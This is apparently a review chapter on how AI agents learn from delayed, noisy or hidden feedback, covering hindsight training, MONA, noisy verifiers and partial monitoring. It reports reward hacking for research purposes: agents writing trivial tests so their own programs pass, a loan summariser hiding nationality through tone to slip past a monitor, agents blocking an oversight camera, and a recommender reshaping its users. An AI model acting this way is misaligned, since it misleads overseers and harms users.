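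The habit also appeared slightly outside shopping. On the question-answering part of HaluEval, which tests whether a model can recognise made-up answers, Llama-3-8B scored 57% before training, 50% after training on shopping with immediate feedback, and 58% after training with hindsight.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one of two assistants, both based on Llama-3-8B. Each person received a requirement, chose questions to ask, made a decision and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, rated the service again and chose whether to return the product.

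| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A shop that collected ratings only at the checkout would have had no reason to prefer the second assistant.

The study covered only ten shopping scenarios, and nobody spent their own money or went on to use the product. The outcomes were also unusually easy to simulate, because a table already listed every product's features. No such table exists for how a software repair will affect users next month. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query to a world model may not be enough for long chains of cause and effect.

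Hindsight can also leave things out. In one failure case, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The shop had two such models, at $770 and $950, but the hindsight-trained assistant said that only the $950 one qualified. The customer bought it, and it did have adjustable racks. Partial hindsight covers only the product the customer bought, so this customer would never have learned about the wasted $180.

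### Plans that pay off later

Even if the company waits for real results, an agent can learn to influence the results it is scored on. This is a form of reward hacking, which means getting a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) identifies scoring only the outcome as a major weakness in training agents on long tasks. It describes agents that call a search tool, as the procedure requires, but guess the answer without using what the tool returned.

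*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) focuses on hacks that need at least two steps, none of which would be enough alone. In its main example, Gemini 1.5 Flash first writes ten tests for a programming problem. Another copy of the model rates the tests from 0 to 1 for valid inputs and correct expected outputs, but isn't asked whether they cover the problem. The agent then writes the program, and its reward is the share of its own tests that the program passes, minus a small penalty for length. The test rating counts a tenth as much as the program's reward. Because Gemini was already good at such problems, the researchers told it to act as a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement through training.

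With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learned to write correct but trivial tests that all had the same answer. For a function that counts items in a list, it might test only empty lists and then write a program that always returns 0. The agent earned a high reward, but its programs did badly on thorough tests that the researchers had held back.

The alternative, MONA, stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It scores each step on its immediate reward plus an evaluator's judgment of how useful the step will be later, and passes nothing back from later steps. Here is the difference with invented ratings, leaving out the length penalty:

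| Tests written | Weighted test rating | Share passed later | Score for writing the tests, ordinary training | Score for writing the tests, MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.095 | 0.60 | 0.695 | 0.095 |
| Trivial | 0.090 | 1.00 | 1.090 | 0.090 |

Ordinary training reinforces the trivial tests because they make the second step easy, while MONA slightly favours the thorough ones. Across ten training runs with each method, MONA's agents earned less measured reward but wrote better programs. Both methods used the same ratings, so the improvement came from scoring the first step independently of the second step's result.

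The result depends on the gap between 0.095 and 0.090. In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, an interview with one of the researchers, Filan (2025) objects that a rater who scored only correctness would rate both kinds of test equally, and that trivial tests are easier to write. Lindner replied that the rating model probably had a slight bias towards fuller tests, though the team hadn't run an experiment that rewarded correctness alone. He considers this bias realistic because a human reviewer would also find ten near-identical tests odd. The evaluator therefore has to rate the plan's first step slightly below honest work, even if it doesn't recognise the plan.

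MONA also does not prevent hacks that need only one step. The agent sometimes wrote a program with a special case for each test, and the researchers used the length penalty to discourage this. They argue that single-step hacks are easier to catch than plans spread over many steps.

### What short horizons cost

In the test-writing task, MONA lost only reward that the agent didn't deserve. When the final score is accurate, as in the board game Go, losing reward means performing worse. In 2016 the program AlphaGo played a move, now known as Move 37, that experts first took for a blunder and later judged brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say MONA would have had difficulty learning it, because evaluators wouldn't have approved it in advance. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose hacks developers could still mostly detect and fix.

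An agent trained with MONA can still outperform its evaluator. The paper proves that if approval equals the return an expert would get by taking over after the agent's step, and training works perfectly, the agent does at least as well as the expert. The agent chooses the step the expert rates highest, which can be better than the one the expert would have taken. Lindner gives the example of a supervisor who recognises an excellent research proposal that they wouldn't have thought of.

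A designer can also choose a horizon between one step and the whole task. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in Camera Dropbox, a small grid where an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the attempt when it detects a box going in, so an agent that blocks the camera can push in two boxes and score twice. Agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but at least one horizon still gave good results without hacking.

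Later tests of MONA remain limited. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, used the original experiment's released data to confirm the contrast between ordinary training and MONA, but didn't repeat the full neural-network training. Ordinary training ended with 91.5% hacking and 7.7% intended behaviour, while MONA ended with 0% hacking and 99.9% intended behaviour. Those MONA agents had perfect approval, computed from a policy that already behaved well. When Heath replaced it with approval learned from examples, the best agent never hacked but did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. An agent that rarely succeeds at the task has little chance to hack, so this is weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe. The runs with learned approval also lasted at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million originally, and Heath ran most settings only once. Heath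 didn't test the programming task.

### Short-sighted learners that still invest

Agents can learn far-sighted behaviour even when the horizon is set to one step. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examines learners that can do better by changing their own future inputs. A news recommender rewarded for predicting clicks can improve its predictions or make its users more predictable, for instance by driving away those with unusual tastes.

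In one of their tests, the agent plays a game against its own previous move. Cooperating loses the agent half a point now and gains it one point in the next round. An agent that cares only about the present should never cooperate, so cooperation counts as a failure in this test.

A simple policy-gradient learner with a discount factor of 0 passed. But the researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Large populations often learned to cooperate. Each learner still optimized only its immediate reward, but those that happened to cooperate earned more and were copied more often.

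Agents also learned to cooperate without selection between learners. In three of five runs, a single Q-learning agent with a discount factor of 0 cooperated 80–90% of the time. An agent that usually repeats its last move mostly observes the reward for cooperating just after it has cooperated, when the reward is higher, so it can overestimate the immediate value of cooperating.

In a simulated news service, Krueger and colleagues assumed that showing users articles on a topic raised their interest in it, and that users shown topics they disliked tended to leave. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests more and the mix of users faster. This extra change appeared only in recommenders with more than 60% accuracy, so testing weaker ones would not have revealed it. Moving learners between copies of the environment, so that none could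 benefit from the changes it had caused, largely worked in the simple tests but not in the news service.

The repair company could recreate this problem without changing the agent's reward. Suppose reviewers score every patch on the day it arrives, but each quarter the company keeps the version of the agent that received the fewest complaints. If one version happens to make the complaint form harder to find, the company will tend to keep that version.

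### Using forecasts and results together

RLHS and MONA conflict on whether evaluators should see an action's outcomes before approving it. Under MONA, evaluators have to predict those outcomes, which is the weakness RLHS is designed to remove. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent still has an incentive to influence its evaluator's judgment of the current step, and an agent can flatter or mislead a customer in one step. They still argue against showing evaluators the outcomes, and tested a version of this idea in a second task.

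In one task, an agent had to summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it from the summary alone. By design, nationality predicted the rewarded decision perfectly, while the applicant's finances matched it only 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the agent to encode nationality in the summary. MONA, with approval from a model that checked for references to nationality, reached roughly the best score possible without using nationality. When approval instead depended on how well a frozen copy of the model decided from each summary, the agent learned to signal nationality through the summary's tone, even though training passed back no reward from the agent's own later decisions.

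Hindsight from simulated results can correct a mistaken forecast, but it can't correct a score that measures the wrong thing. Simulated results helped in the shop because they showed whether the television had the feature the shopper needed. They did harm here because the loan agent's score rewarded agreement with biased decisions, which the designers wanted to avoid.

Filan describes a case in which an evaluator foresees that a plan will produce a good-looking result but not the objectionable way it will do so, and so might reward the plan. An evaluator who foresees neither has no reason to reward it, and one who foresees both will reject it. Lindner agrees that a prediction market could fail in this way, because some traders would notice the objectionable method and bet on the good-looking result. He thinks this is less likely when a person has to imagine how the plan would work as well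 as what it would produce.

Neither research group tested an evaluator who sees the simulated result and also judges each step that led to it. So far, MONA's combination of short horizons and far-sighted approval has prevented multi-step hacking in two-step language tasks and a small grid. Hindsight has also made short sales conversations more honest. For the repair company, crash rates are a good score for a patch if the agent can't influence the crash reports. If it can, the company would do better with a reviewer who reads the code and ignores the agent's description of it.

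## What do agents learn from feedback that is partly random?

Chance can affect feedback by changing the outcome, as when a burst of traffic crashes the servers after a sound patch. It can also cause an error in the score, as when a test fails because its network connection dropped.

The repair company wants the agent to ignore errors in the score, but it may well want the agent to avoid patches that sometimes turn out badly. It can often tell the two apart by measuring again. If it reruns the test on the same patch and gets a different result, the error was in the score, whereas a crash that really happened will still be in the logs when the company rereads them.

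### How an unreliable verifier weakens the signal

A verifier that returns pass or fail has two error rates that matter. Let t be the true-positive rate, the share of correct attempts that it passes, and f the false-positive rate, the share of wrong attempts that it passes. Assume for now that these rates don't depend on how the agent behaves, so it can't seek out the errors. If the agent succeeds on a fraction p of its attempts, then

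observed pass rate = t·p + f·(1 − p) = f + J·p

where J = t − f. Statisticians call J Youden's index.

With t = 0.9 and f = 0.3, J is 0.6. An agent that succeeds 20% of the time appears to succeed 42% of the time, and one that succeeds 60% of the time appears to succeed 66%. The real gap of 40 points shrinks to 24. The number of attempts needed to detect a gap grows with the inverse square of its size, so the company would need about 2.8 times as many (1/0.6²) if the scores varied as much as before. In this example they vary slightly more, which raises the figure to about 3.25.

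The false-positive rate alone does not harm the average update, because it adds the same amount to every attempt's expected reward and GRPO subtracts the group's average. This leaves J, the difference in expected reward between correct and wrong attempts. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) show that in an idealised version of GRPO the average advantage of a correct attempt exceeds that of a wrong one by J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the observed rewards. They conclude that training with J = 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps as training with a perfect verifier. The number of steps grows as 1/J, not 1/J², because their model averages over so many attempts that sampling noise disappears.

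At J = 0, the verdict contains no information about correctness, as with a coin flip or a verifier that passes everything. The updates then average zero and the policy drifts. If J is negative, wrong attempts pass more often than correct ones, and further training makes the agent worse. A company that knew J was negative could reverse the verdicts.

### How well J predicts training

Rad and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, to write Python programs. They checked each program against tests and then flipped some of the verdicts at random. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems at the first attempt. The table shows its accuracy after 1,410 training steps, averaged over five runs.

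| J | Correct programs passed | Wrong programs passed | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 90% | 20% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 70% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | 0.2% |

The order matches what J predicts, and the model lost nearly all its ability when J was only slightly negative. The length limit on answers may have caused part of that collapse. Rad and colleagues note that a deteriorating model may write longer answers, and an answer over the limit gets 0 even if it was on course to be correct, which lowers J further.

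The two rows with J = 0.3 differ, so J alone doesn't determine the result. False positives harm learning more than false negatives do. Rad and colleagues say their theory supports this, but the result they cite, on the last stage of training, implies the opposite, because in it errors vanish faster when the verifier never rejects a correct answer. The better explanation is σ, the quantity GRPO divides by. When the verifier passes few programs, σ is small and each pass counts for more. At the model's initial success rate, with the experiment's groups of eight attempts, the average push towards correct programs works out about a quarter stronger with only false negatives than with only false positives.

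Rad and colleagues summarise their theory as "rate, not fate", meaning that as long as J is positive, noise delays learning without changing where it ends. Their experiment was too short to test that. It also left out the KL penalty, a common part of training that discourages the model from moving away from its starting behaviour. In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) prove that noise strictly lowers the final success rate when this penalty is used, because errors weaken the effect of the reward but not that of the penalty. For instance, with an initial success rate of 30% and a heavy penalty (a weight of 2), their formula gives a final success rate of 54% with a perfect verifier and 44% with the verifier above that had rates of 0.9 and 0.3.

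*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of verifier errors, finds that random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that the agent can learn to trigger do far more damage. In one of these studies, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters reached 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, even though the researchers had flipped the rewards on 40% of the training questions. With correct rewards, it reached 75.9%. But in the same study, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters collapsed when only 30% were flipped, which gives a J of 0.4 and should only have slowed learning. A positive J therefore doesn't guarantee that a particular model will learn.

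The review also shows that J differs widely between real verifiers. On MATH-500, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and passed no wrong ones, so its J was about 0.90. A language model acting as the verifier passed 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, for a J of about 0.50. J can also change with the model being checked. One verifier that had no reference answers caught 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% of those from strong ones, so its J for strong models was at most 0.17. A company should therefore measure J on its agent's current attempts, and measure it again as the agent improves.

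### Correcting for known error rates

If the company knows both rates, it can replace each observed reward r with (r − f)/J. With rates of 0.9 and 0.3, a pass becomes 1.17 and a fail becomes −0.5. A correct attempt then averages

0.9 × 1.17 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 1

and a wrong one averages 0.3 × 1.17 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0, as they would with a perfect verifier. Ordinary GRPO cancels this correction, because subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation removes any shift or stretch. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore apply it in a variant called Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide, or they divide by an estimate of what the standard deviation would have been without errors.

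The first test of the correction used artificial reward errors on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With 30% false positives and 40% false negatives, a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters reached 62.2% without the correction and 68.3% with it, compared with 74.3% when the rewards were accurate. The second test used existing reward models, which are networks trained to score answers, and estimated their error rates from labelled examples. The largest gain was 6.7 points, for a small Llama model. On programming problems, where the reward model accepted 53% of wrong answers, the gains were 1.5 and 0.1 points.

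The correction can't restore information that the verifier lost. In Dr. GRPO, after subtracting the average, the correction amounts to multiplying every advantage by 1/J. This restores the reward's weight relative to the KL penalty but increases the noise by the same factor. A weaker penalty or a larger step size might therefore produce some of the measured gain. One Llama model did better with slightly wrong rewards and the correction (71.0%) than with accurate rewards (65.7%), which also suggests that the training settings affected the results.

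The correction also assumes that errors occur at random. According to Gupta and Joshi, a related method failed when the wrong reference answers came from the model's own mistakes, even when researchers gave the method the true error rates.

### When random rewards improve a model

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that coin-flip rewards raised the MATH-500 accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 49.4% to 70.8%, even though such rewards have a J of 0 and so shouldn't teach a model anything. That is a gain of 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 from rewarding correct answers and 24.1 from rewarding selected wrong answers. Llama and OLMo models mostly gained nothing from coin-flip rewards or got worse.

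Before training, the Qwen model wrote Python code as part of its reasoning in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code. After training, it did so in over 90%. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. Training had somehow made a useful habit more common, but this can't fully explain the improvement. If every answer had used code and such answers had remained 60.9% accurate, accuracy would have risen by 11.5 points, about half the observed gain.

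A later version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the effect to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far one update can raise a token's probability. If the limit is 20%, a token with a probability of 50% can rise to 60%, but a token at 5% can rise only to 6%. Random rewards push every token up and down equally often, but the limit gives likely tokens more room to rise. Training would then strengthen whatever the model already tended to do, which would help Qwen because its tendencies happened to be good.

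In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) calculate that this bias is too small to provide a meaningful learning signal. They find that clipping makes a model's answers less varied, which doesn't by itself make them more accurate. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models. Their explanation is that random rewards do less damage to a stronger model because it writes fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by luck.

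Others suspect that the Qwen model had seen the test. The main evidence, cited by Gupta and Joshi, comes from *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025). Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the text of 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On a benchmark that Qwen couldn't have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for the layers where memorised answers take over from reasoning. Shao and colleagues' results also fit this suspicion. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the model, rewards other than correct ones changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

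In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found gains on newly generated arithmetic problems, so memorised tests can't account for everything. They took two versions of the same OLMo model, one saved at the end of its general training and the other slightly later, after it had started on a more selective mixture of texts. They recorded attempts from each version, assigned random rewards, and trained both versions on the same attempts and rewards, with 16 runs for each combination.

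| Source of the attempts | Version trained | Accuracy before | Average gain | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier | 2.5% | +0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | Later | 13.5% | +4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Later version | Earlier | 2.5% | +2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later | 13.5% | +13.7 points | 57.0% |

The later version gained more from identical data, so the number of wrong answers that happened to get a reward can't explain the difference. The prompt also mattered. Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens and trained a still later version with random rewards. When the prompt kept its instruction to solve a maths problem, the best of 32 runs went from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. When the instruction was also replaced with random tokens, no run exceeded 23%. They conclude that random updates can bring out a skill the model already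 has but doesn't reliably use, provided the prompt calls it up.

Learning from partly random feedback is less dependable than the best runs suggest. The average gain was 4.5 points and the best result was 80%, which means that most runs gained little or got worse. To find the best run, someone would have to test every run against correct answers, and that selection would supply the information the rewards lacked.

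J therefore measures how much a model can learn from a verifier, but a model can improve for other reasons. If the repair agent gets better during training, the company can't conclude that its tests are a good guide. It should also train a copy with random rewards and compare the two, preferably repeating the comparison with models from more than one developer. Researchers have rarely used such a variety of models. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model.

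### Accurate scores that barely differ

An agent can learn slowly from error-free scores if they are too close together. Suppose one reward model gives three patches 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, in the right order, and another gives them 0.1, 0.9 and 0.8, with the best two in the wrong order. The first ranks the patches more accurately, but the second pushes the agent much harder away from the worst patch.

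Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, turn this into a theorem. Their "reward variance" is the spread of the scores across the answers that a model is likely to write for one prompt. It has nothing to do with random error, since a perfectly consistent score can have a high variance or a low one. They prove that the time needed to raise the true reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to

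(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

when training follows the exact gradient. If the variance is 1,000 times lower, this minimum time is ten times longer. The reason is that a policy-gradient update depends on differences between scores, and when the differences are tiny the gradient is too. The proof also rules out the possibility that the gradient quickly recovers as training proceeds.

Razin and colleagues used a high-quality reward model in place of the true reward. They compressed its scores without changing their order to make a perfectly accurate reward model with a variance of 0.11. They also trained five ordinary reward models, which correctly ranked 59% to 66% of pairs of the language model's own answers and had variances from 0.31 to 0.63. After adjusting all the scores to a common scale, they used each reward model to train a 2.8-billion-parameter language model. Training with the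 perfectly accurate reward model raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training with less accurate ones. Across all the reward models, the gain in true reward after one pass through the data had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the language model's own answers. The gain correlated most strongly with an average of variance and accuracy, at 0.94.

For the first couple of passes, training with one of the ordinary reward models worked better than training with the true reward. This advantage didn't last, because gains in true reward levelled off sooner with the reward model and could reverse as the language model began to exploit its mistakes. A company that trains briefly may therefore prefer a reward model that gives clearly different scores to different attempts, but accuracy matters more the longer it trains.

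The best source of reward also depends on the agent. A test suite that gives different scores to a weak agent's patches may pass every patch from a strong one. A pass-or-fail score has variance p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate, so the variance is highest when the agent passes half the time. Rad and colleagues likewise find that their idealised version of GRPO learns fastest from problems that the model solves about half the time. As the repair agent improves, the company needs harder tests, even if nothing is wrong with the old ones.

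### Learning an average or a distribution

With chance in the outcome, the score is right each time but the same action leads to different results. Suppose one way of fixing slow pages always saves users 10 minutes a day. Another saves them 30 minutes on 80% of days and costs them 70 minutes on the rest. Both save 10 minutes on average. A learner that tracks averages adjusts its estimate v after each reward r by

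v ← v + η(r − v)

where η is a small step size. It ends up with an estimate of about 10 for both fixes and has no record of the bad days.

Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the whole range of returns. One way to do this is to keep several estimates for each action and adjust each one asymmetrically:

q ← q + ητ if r is above q

q ← q − η(1 − τ) if r is below q

With τ = 0.1, a result above q raises the estimate a little, and a result below q lowers it nine times as much. These adjustments balance when a tenth of the results fall below q. The estimate settles at 10 for the steady fix and at −70 for the variable one. Estimates with other values of τ cover the rest of the range.

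An agent that learns the distribution of returns can still choose the action with the best average, and often does. In 2017 Marc Bellemare, Will Dabney and Rémi Munos trained agents to predict a probability for each of 51 possible returns in Atari games. These agents scored higher than agents that predicted only the average, although both kinds chose actions by the average. So learning the distribution can improve performance without making an agent cautious. It also makes caution possible, because a company that especially wants to avoid bad days can use the learned distribution to calculate each action's average utility, and not just the utility of its average return.

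An agent can't tell from the distribution of rewards where the variation comes from. If a faulty test rejects a fifth of good patches at random, the agent will learn that good patches are risky, and a cautious agent will avoid them even though users would never have noticed a problem.

### Caution from a few bad draws

A learner can also become cautious without being designed to. Suppose a safe option always gives a reward of 0, and a risky one gives +1 60% of the time and −1 otherwise, for an average of 0.2. The learner tries the risky option once and from then on picks whichever option has the better average so far. If the first draw is −1, it switches to the safe option and never collects the data that would correct its mistake. Even after a good start, a later run of losses can pull the risky option's average below zero. The probability that the average ever falls below zero is 0.4/0.6,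 so two-thirds of such learners permanently abandon the better option.

A learner that overrates an option soon discovers the mistake, because it keeps choosing that option. But if it underrates an option, it stops choosing it and gets no further feedback to correct the error. Jerker Denrell and James March named this the hot stove effect in 2001, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one.

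Occasional experiments are the usual remedy. In the ε-greedy method, the learner picks a random option with a small probability ε and otherwise picks the one with the best average. Haupt and Narayanan (2022), in *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms*, prove that this learner can still end up strongly averse to risk. Their theorem has three main conditions:

- The probability of experimenting shrinks towards zero, but slowly enough that the learner never stops experimenting altogether. Setting ε to 1/t in round t would do.
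- One of the best options always pays the same amount.
- The payoffs of every other option vary continuously and symmetrically around their average.

Under these conditions, the probability that the learner chooses the steady option approaches 1, even if a risky option is equally good on average.

The proof follows the running total of the risky option's payoffs, taking the safe payoff as 0. The total changes only when the learner chooses the risky option, and when the total is negative, the learner does so only by experimenting. With two options and ε = 0.02, it chooses the risky option in 99% of rounds when the total is positive and 1% when it is negative, so a hundred draws of that option take about 101 rounds above zero and 10,000 below it. Even if half of all draws happen on each side, the learner spends about 99% of its time preferring the safe option.

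Regret, the usual measure of performance, doesn't reflect a preference between two options with the same average payoff, because choosing either one adds nothing to regret. An algorithm can therefore have an excellent regret guarantee and still strongly prefer the safer option, even though nobody intended it to. In simulations, the preference also lasted a long time when the risky option was better, with payoffs spread evenly between −1 and 1.2, while the safe option always gave 0. Haupt and Narayanan worry that a lender using this kind of algorithm could turn away applicants from groups with more variable credit records, even if they were at least as likely to repay.

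They offer two corrections. One gives more weight to results from options that the learner was unlikely to choose, by dividing each payoff by the square root of the probability of choosing it. This removes the bias when there are only two options and the learner experiments enough, but it failed in a simulation with three. Dividing by the probability itself goes too far and makes the learner seek risk. The other correction adds a bonus to each option's average:

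ρ √(log t / N)

Here N is the number of times the learner has chosen the option by round t. An option's bonus grows until the learner tries it again. This works for any number of options if ρ is large enough, though a ρ of 0.02 was too small in the simulations.

The theorem covers a simple learner with a list of options, and it doesn't apply directly to language models. But GRPO also learns only from what the model samples. If the repair agent's first few attempts at a new method fail by bad luck, training makes the agent try the method less often, so it has fewer chances to discover that the method works. Rad and colleagues' model shows a related effect even with a perfect verifier. When several approaches are correct, the one that starts with the highest probability eventually replaces the others. If two start with equal probability, chance in the sampling can determine which one remains.

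Some curiosity-driven agents earn an exploration bonus whenever they fail to predict what they will see next, which sends them to unfamiliar places. But random input never becomes predictable, so it keeps earning them the bonus. In 2018 Yuri Burda and colleagues put a television in a simulated maze and let the agent change the channel at random, which drastically slowed its learning of the maze. A repair agent with such a bonus might keep rerunning an unreliable test because it could never predict the result. Rewarding the agent for improving its predictions, instead of for its errors, removes this incentive because predictions of random input don't improve.

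## Can an agent learn when it cannot see its reward?

When a patch drives away a user who never complains, the repair agent receives no penalty. It may still learn if it can find out what happened some other way, though how quickly it learns depends partly on how hard that is.

### The price of information

In the simplest model, called partial monitoring, a learner plays T rounds against an opponent who has secretly chosen an outcome for each round. The learner's action and the outcome determine a signal and a loss, which is a reward with the sign reversed. The learner knows from the start which signal and loss each combination produces, but it sees only the signal.

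Lattimore and Szepesvári (2018), in *Cleaning up the neighborhood*, describe a spam filter that loses 1 point for each wrong label but gets no feedback on which labels were wrong. It can also answer "don't know", which loses c points and reveals whether the message was spam. They prove that every game with finitely many actions and outcomes belongs to one of four classes, and versions of the spam filter illustrate all four. Regret is the extra loss compared with giving the best single answer in all T rounds, and the last column omits constants.

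| Class | Version of the spam filter | Growth of regret | At a million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | "Don't know" is free | 0 | 0 |
| Easy | "Don't know" costs 0.25 | √T | 1,000 |
| Hard | "Don't know" costs 0.75 | T^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| Hopeless | The filter can't answer "don't know" | T | 1,000,000 |

With a penalty of 0.25 for asking, "don't know" is the best answer whenever 25% to 75% of messages are spam. If the share is close to 25%, the filter may not have enough data to determine whether asking or labeling everything "not spam" is better. The two options then have almost the same average penalty, so asking adds little if any penalty when the information is most useful.

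With a penalty of 0.75 points, asking is always at least 0.25 points worse than choosing the better label. If the filter asks m times, its estimate of the share of spam is off by about 1/√m, so it could lose about T/√m points over the remaining rounds by choosing the wrong label. The total regret, roughly m + T/√m, is smallest when m is about T^(2/3), and is then of the same order.

The general test uses pairs of competing actions, where a small change in the mix of outcomes can switch which of the two is best. A game is globally observable if the learner can estimate the difference in loss within each pair using the signals from any actions. In the hard spam game, the filter can count −1 for each message that "don't know" reveals as spam and +1 for each it reveals as legitimate. The average is the loss from labelling everything "spam" minus the loss from labelling everything "not spam".

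A game is locally observable if the learner can make these estimates using only actions that do as well as the two competitors when those two tie. The two labels tie when half the messages are spam, and each then loses 0.5 points per message. "Don't know" loses 0.75, so the game is globally but not locally observable, which makes it hard. If "don't know" lost exactly 0.5, the game would still be easy, even though "don't know" would never be the only best answer. Lattimore and Szepesvári classified games with such options, which earlier classifications had left out. *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* (2023) extends the four classes to games where losses and signals depend linearly on a hidden quantity, but only for finitely many actions.

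The repair company's equivalent of "don't know" would be to phone users after a patch. If it can't do that and has no other sign of who has left, its problem is hopeless however long the agent trains.

### Paying to look, then stopping

A spam filter's answers don't affect later messages, whereas an agent's actions change its situation. Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024), in *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards*, study this case using a monitored Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is the usual loop of states, actions and rewards, and the monitored version adds a monitor, such as a sensor or a human supervisor, with its own states and costs. After each action the environment produces a reward r_E, and the monitor determines whether the agent sees that reward or only a mark meaning "unobservable". The agent has to maximise

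Σ γᵗ (r_E + r_M)

where r_M is the monitor's own reward, usually a cost. Environment rewards count towards the total even when the agent can't see them.

In the paper's main example, an agent stands in a corridor with a small coin nearby and a large coin at the far end. It sees what a coin is worth only if it has pushed a button that turns on a monitor. Suppose the small coin is worth 0.1 and is one step away, while the large coin is worth 1 and is six steps away. Each step with the monitor on subtracts 0.2 from the agent's reward, and the discount factor is 0.99. The best plan is to walk to the large coin with the monitor off, for a return of 0.94, but the agent can't know this until it has accepted the monitoring penalty to see what the coins are worth.

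Many exploration methods rely on optimism, meaning that the agent assumes anything it hasn't tried is excellent, tries it, and lowers its estimate if the reward is lower than expected. If this agent assumes that both coins are worth 1, it values the near one at 0.99 and the far one at 0.94, so it takes the near one. It doesn't see the reward, so its estimate stays at 1 and it makes the same choice every time, for a true return of about 0.1. The button never seems worth pushing, because pushing it lowers the return by a known amount and the agent's estimates for the coins are already as high as they can be. Adding a visible penalty for every step doesn't help, since taking the near coin ends the penalties sooner.

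Parisi and colleagues separate exploration from reward. Their agent counts how often it has taken each action in each state, and sets the least-tried combination as its goal. It heads for that goal if (log t)/N is above a fixed threshold, where t is the number of steps so far and N is the count for that combination. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest estimated return. Because log t grows slowly, the share of time spent exploring shrinks towards zero. The agent learns separately how to reach each goal quickly, which it can do without seeing any rewards.

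The researchers compared this method with five others in small simulated worlds with several kinds of monitor. One monitor hid half of the non-zero rewards at random, and another revealed rewards only after a correct sequence of penalized actions. Over 100 runs of each test, only their method found the best policy in the vast majority of runs in every world. Optimism worked best when every reward was visible and nothing happened by chance, but it failed even when rewards were just hidden at random.

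### Rewards that never become visible

The guarantee for that method requires that the agent can see every reward under some circumstances. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) drops this requirement. In its example, an agent can go right to a snake, up to some gold bars, or left to something it can never see. The unseen object could be another snake or a treasure worth more than the gold, and the agent can't learn which from experience. The paper proposes that the agent follow the policy that does best in the worst of the worlds it can't tell apart, so here it takes the gold even if the unseen object is the treasure.

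An agent that assumed the worst too soon would never discover rewards that are only rarely visible. The algorithm therefore alternates between episodes in which the agent tries to reveal unseen rewards and episodes in which it treats every unseen reward as the lowest possible. If a monitor reveals a reward 5% of the time, the chance of missing it 90 times in a row is only about 1%, so pessimism is fairly safe after 90 failures. Kazemipour and colleagues also prove a limit on how many steps the agent spends performing clearly worse than the cautious policy. The limit is proportional to 1/ρ, where ρ is the smallest non-zero probability of seeing a reward, so it is 20 times higher at 5% than at 100%.

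The algorithm beat the earlier one on 43 of 48 benchmarks and matched it on the other five. In one hard test, an agent that knew in advance how the monitor worked needed 30% fewer steps on average. But in the test with permanently hidden rewards, all of those rewards were −10, the lowest possible value, so being pessimistic about them was correct by design.

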